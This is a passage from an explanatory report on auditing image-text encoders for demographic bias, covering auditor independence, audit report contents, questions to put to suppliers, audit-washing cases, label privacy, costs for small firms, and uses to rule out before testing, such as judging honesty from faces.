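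A single round of suggestions may miss a skew that grows with use. The auditor should therefore have each account download its top suggestions and request new ones, repeating this perhaps ten times. A small live trial should follow, because simulated clicks may not resemble real ones. This test is inferred from how recommenders use embeddings and from the experiments on advertising, and it does not appear in any audit framework cited above.

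The company should also set a pass mark for how well the suggestions suit users whose interests are unusual for their gender.

### Inside and outside auditors

Employees usually have better access to the system, while outside auditors have more freedom to publish unfavorable findings. Birhane and colleagues found that an audit's goal, target, scope and communication mattered more than the type of auditor or the timing. Audits that named a specific system and made specific demands were more likely to lead to change.

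Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much auditors gain from seeing inside a model. They trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps between two groups and had a neural network estimate each gap from limited information. Giving the network more queries or making it larger helped more than giving it access to the classifiers' internals. In a separate experiment, internal access was decisive for detecting false evidence, where a developer might substitute the model's response to a different input.

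The classifiers in the first experiment had only five inputs, so the results may not carry over fully to image encoders. Still, the results suggest that an outside auditor can measure a skew without examining the model's internals, and needs deeper access mainly when it has reason to distrust the supplier.

*Outsider Oversight* (2022) warns that outside auditors can be compromised when the company they audit chooses and pays them, and that nondisclosure agreements can hide their findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the largest AI developers, recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and be free to choose the measures. It also proposes standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

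An auditor can be financially independent and still share the model's errors. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) treats reliance on the same underlying technology as a separate threat to independence. For example, an audit of CLIP would have this problem if it used CLIP to label the people in its test images.

### The audit report

Outsiders should be able to check the auditor's conclusions. Jin and colleagues found that the DNA software reports left out details needed to do this. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a standard structure covering scope, level of assurance (how confident the auditors are and why), conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The table expands that list for image-text models.

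| Item | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Use | Who will use the product and for what, who could be harmed, and which uses the company forbids |
| System | Fingerprint of the encoder, source of its training data, other components, settings and test dates |
| Auditors | Names, employer, source of payment, and anything they asked to see but could not |
| People consulted | Whom the company asked, what it paid them, and what it changed as a result |
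| Test material | Source and number of pictures in each group, source of the group labels, and exact wording of queries |
| Measures | Formulas, number of search results counted, and reference shares |
| Pass marks | The limits, the reasons for them and the date the company set them |
| Results | Figures for every query and group, with the range that chance could produce |
| Changes tried | Every remedy, including those that failed or increased another bias |
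| Gaps | Groups, phrases and situations that the auditors did not test |
| Decision | Who approved or stopped the launch, with any conditions and disagreements |
| Expiry | Changes that would make the results out of date |

The hospital company's report would include the results for all 20 occupations and for the first encoder, which failed. If it gave only the final encoder's average MaxSkew of 0.13, readers would not learn that the results for surgeons had been a problem, or that a change to the ranking could bring it back. The company can publish a summary without the staff photographs, but should give the full report to the people who approve the launch.

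### Questions for a supplier

A company that buys an encoder, or a search tool built on one, should get written answers before it signs. The contract should also include terms for a sudden loss of service. Davis and colleagues describe how the Argentine firm Belo lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts.

- Which exact version will the company receive, and how much notice will it get before that version changes or disappears?
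- What data did the developer train the encoder on, and did it use another image-text model to filter that data?
- Which groups, phrases and languages did the developer test, and can the buyer see the pictures and reference shares?
- What was the worst result for any single phrase, not just the average?
- Did the developer debias the model, and which results got worse?
- If the supplier offers an audit report, which version does it cover, and who paid for it?
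- Will the buyer get similarity scores, or only labels and rankings?
- May the buyer test the model and publish the results?
- What will the supplier do, and by when, if the buyer finds a serious bias?

The question about publishing matters because researchers who probe models can lose access or face legal threats, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes. If a supplier refuses to answer most of these questions, its model may still be good, but the buyer should plan to test it as thoroughly as a model it had downloaded for free.

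### When an audit gives a bad product cover

Critics argue that audits can make a harmful product look respectable. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and set the audit's scope. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the findings. According to Birhane and colleagues, HireVue did not announce that it would stop using facial analysis until a privacy group had filed a formal complaint with US regulators.

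New York City's audit law for hiring software doesn't require an employer to do anything when an audit finds a disparity, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers can decide whether the law covers their software, so a missing report doesn't prove that an employer broke it. In December 2025 a state audit called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

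The criticism is strong against audits whose results have no consequences, but weaker against an audit that can stop a launch, as the hospital company's limits would have done. Twitter's decision on image cropping shows that public scrutiny can lead a company to withdraw software. The best safeguard is to claim only what the test showed. Others can check the claim "this version passed these 20 searches" but not "our AI is free of bias."

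### The harms of collecting group labels

Auditors need group labels, but collecting them carries risks. A label based on appearance can misgender someone, and a file of employees' ethnicities could leak or reach a manager. Staff may also find it hard to refuse when their employer asks for this information. Raji and colleagues saw privacy as an immediate concern even for the smiling photo booth, because it handles images of faces.

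These risks are a reason to collect less data, but not to skip the test, since a stereotype affects people whether or not anyone measures it. The company can test the encoder on public or computer-generated faces first, and then ask for volunteers for the part that needs its own photographs. It should keep the labels separate from personnel records, limit who can see them and delete them when they are no longer needed. Even then, it should not publish a separate table row for a department with only one Black surgeon, because readers could identify that person.

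Some methods start without group labels. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) used an unsupervised tool, which searches for patterns without them. A similar tool could flag clusters of photographs that rarely appear in the results. Someone would still have to look at the photographs to learn whether the excluded people had anything in common, so the method reduces the need for labels but doesn't remove it.

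### What a small firm can afford

The full procedure would strain a firm with five employees. Raji and colleagues allow for a lighter version, and 78% of the tools that Ojewale and colleagues catalogued are free and open-source.

Labelling the pictures for an audit of 20 queries would take roughly 28 hours of work. Fifty results per query make 1,000 pictures, and labelling another 200 suitable pictures per query to estimate the reference shares brings the total to 5,000. The estimate assumes that two people each label every picture and spend ten seconds on each one. Paying people to help choose the queries, fixing problems and repeating the tests could easily cost more than the labelling.

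Several small firms that use the same free encoder could share the cost of testing it, and each would then need to test only its own search page. A firm that still can't afford the work can narrow its product, for example by searching captions instead of faces or by leaving out pictures of people. Cost is a poor reason to skip the audit of a tool that ranks job candidates, because the candidates would bear any harm the firm didn't look for.

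### Uses to refuse without a test

An audit should rule out some uses before testing begins. Suppose a company wants to sort portraits by honesty. A portrait doesn't show who is honest, so the auditor couldn't test the software's accuracy. Finding that it calls women and men dishonest equally often wouldn't justify the use either, because software that picked people at random would also pass that test, and its accusations would still be baseless.

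Software that judges honesty from a portrait can be rejected without testing. Even if honesty turned out to correlate slightly with some feature of people's portraits, the software would still be judging individuals by their appearance, and passing a fairness test would make it easier to sell. The same reasoning applies to software that judges criminality, loyalty or fitness for promotion from a face.

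The hospital company should not refuse every search that contains a word that sounds like a judgement. A designer who searches stock photographs for "a friendly doctor" probably wants someone who is smiling, and nobody will treat the doctor differently as a result. The company can allow that search and still test it for skew, or suggest "a smiling doctor" instead. It should refuse "a trustworthy nurse" if a manager is choosing who will hold the keys to the medicine cabinet.
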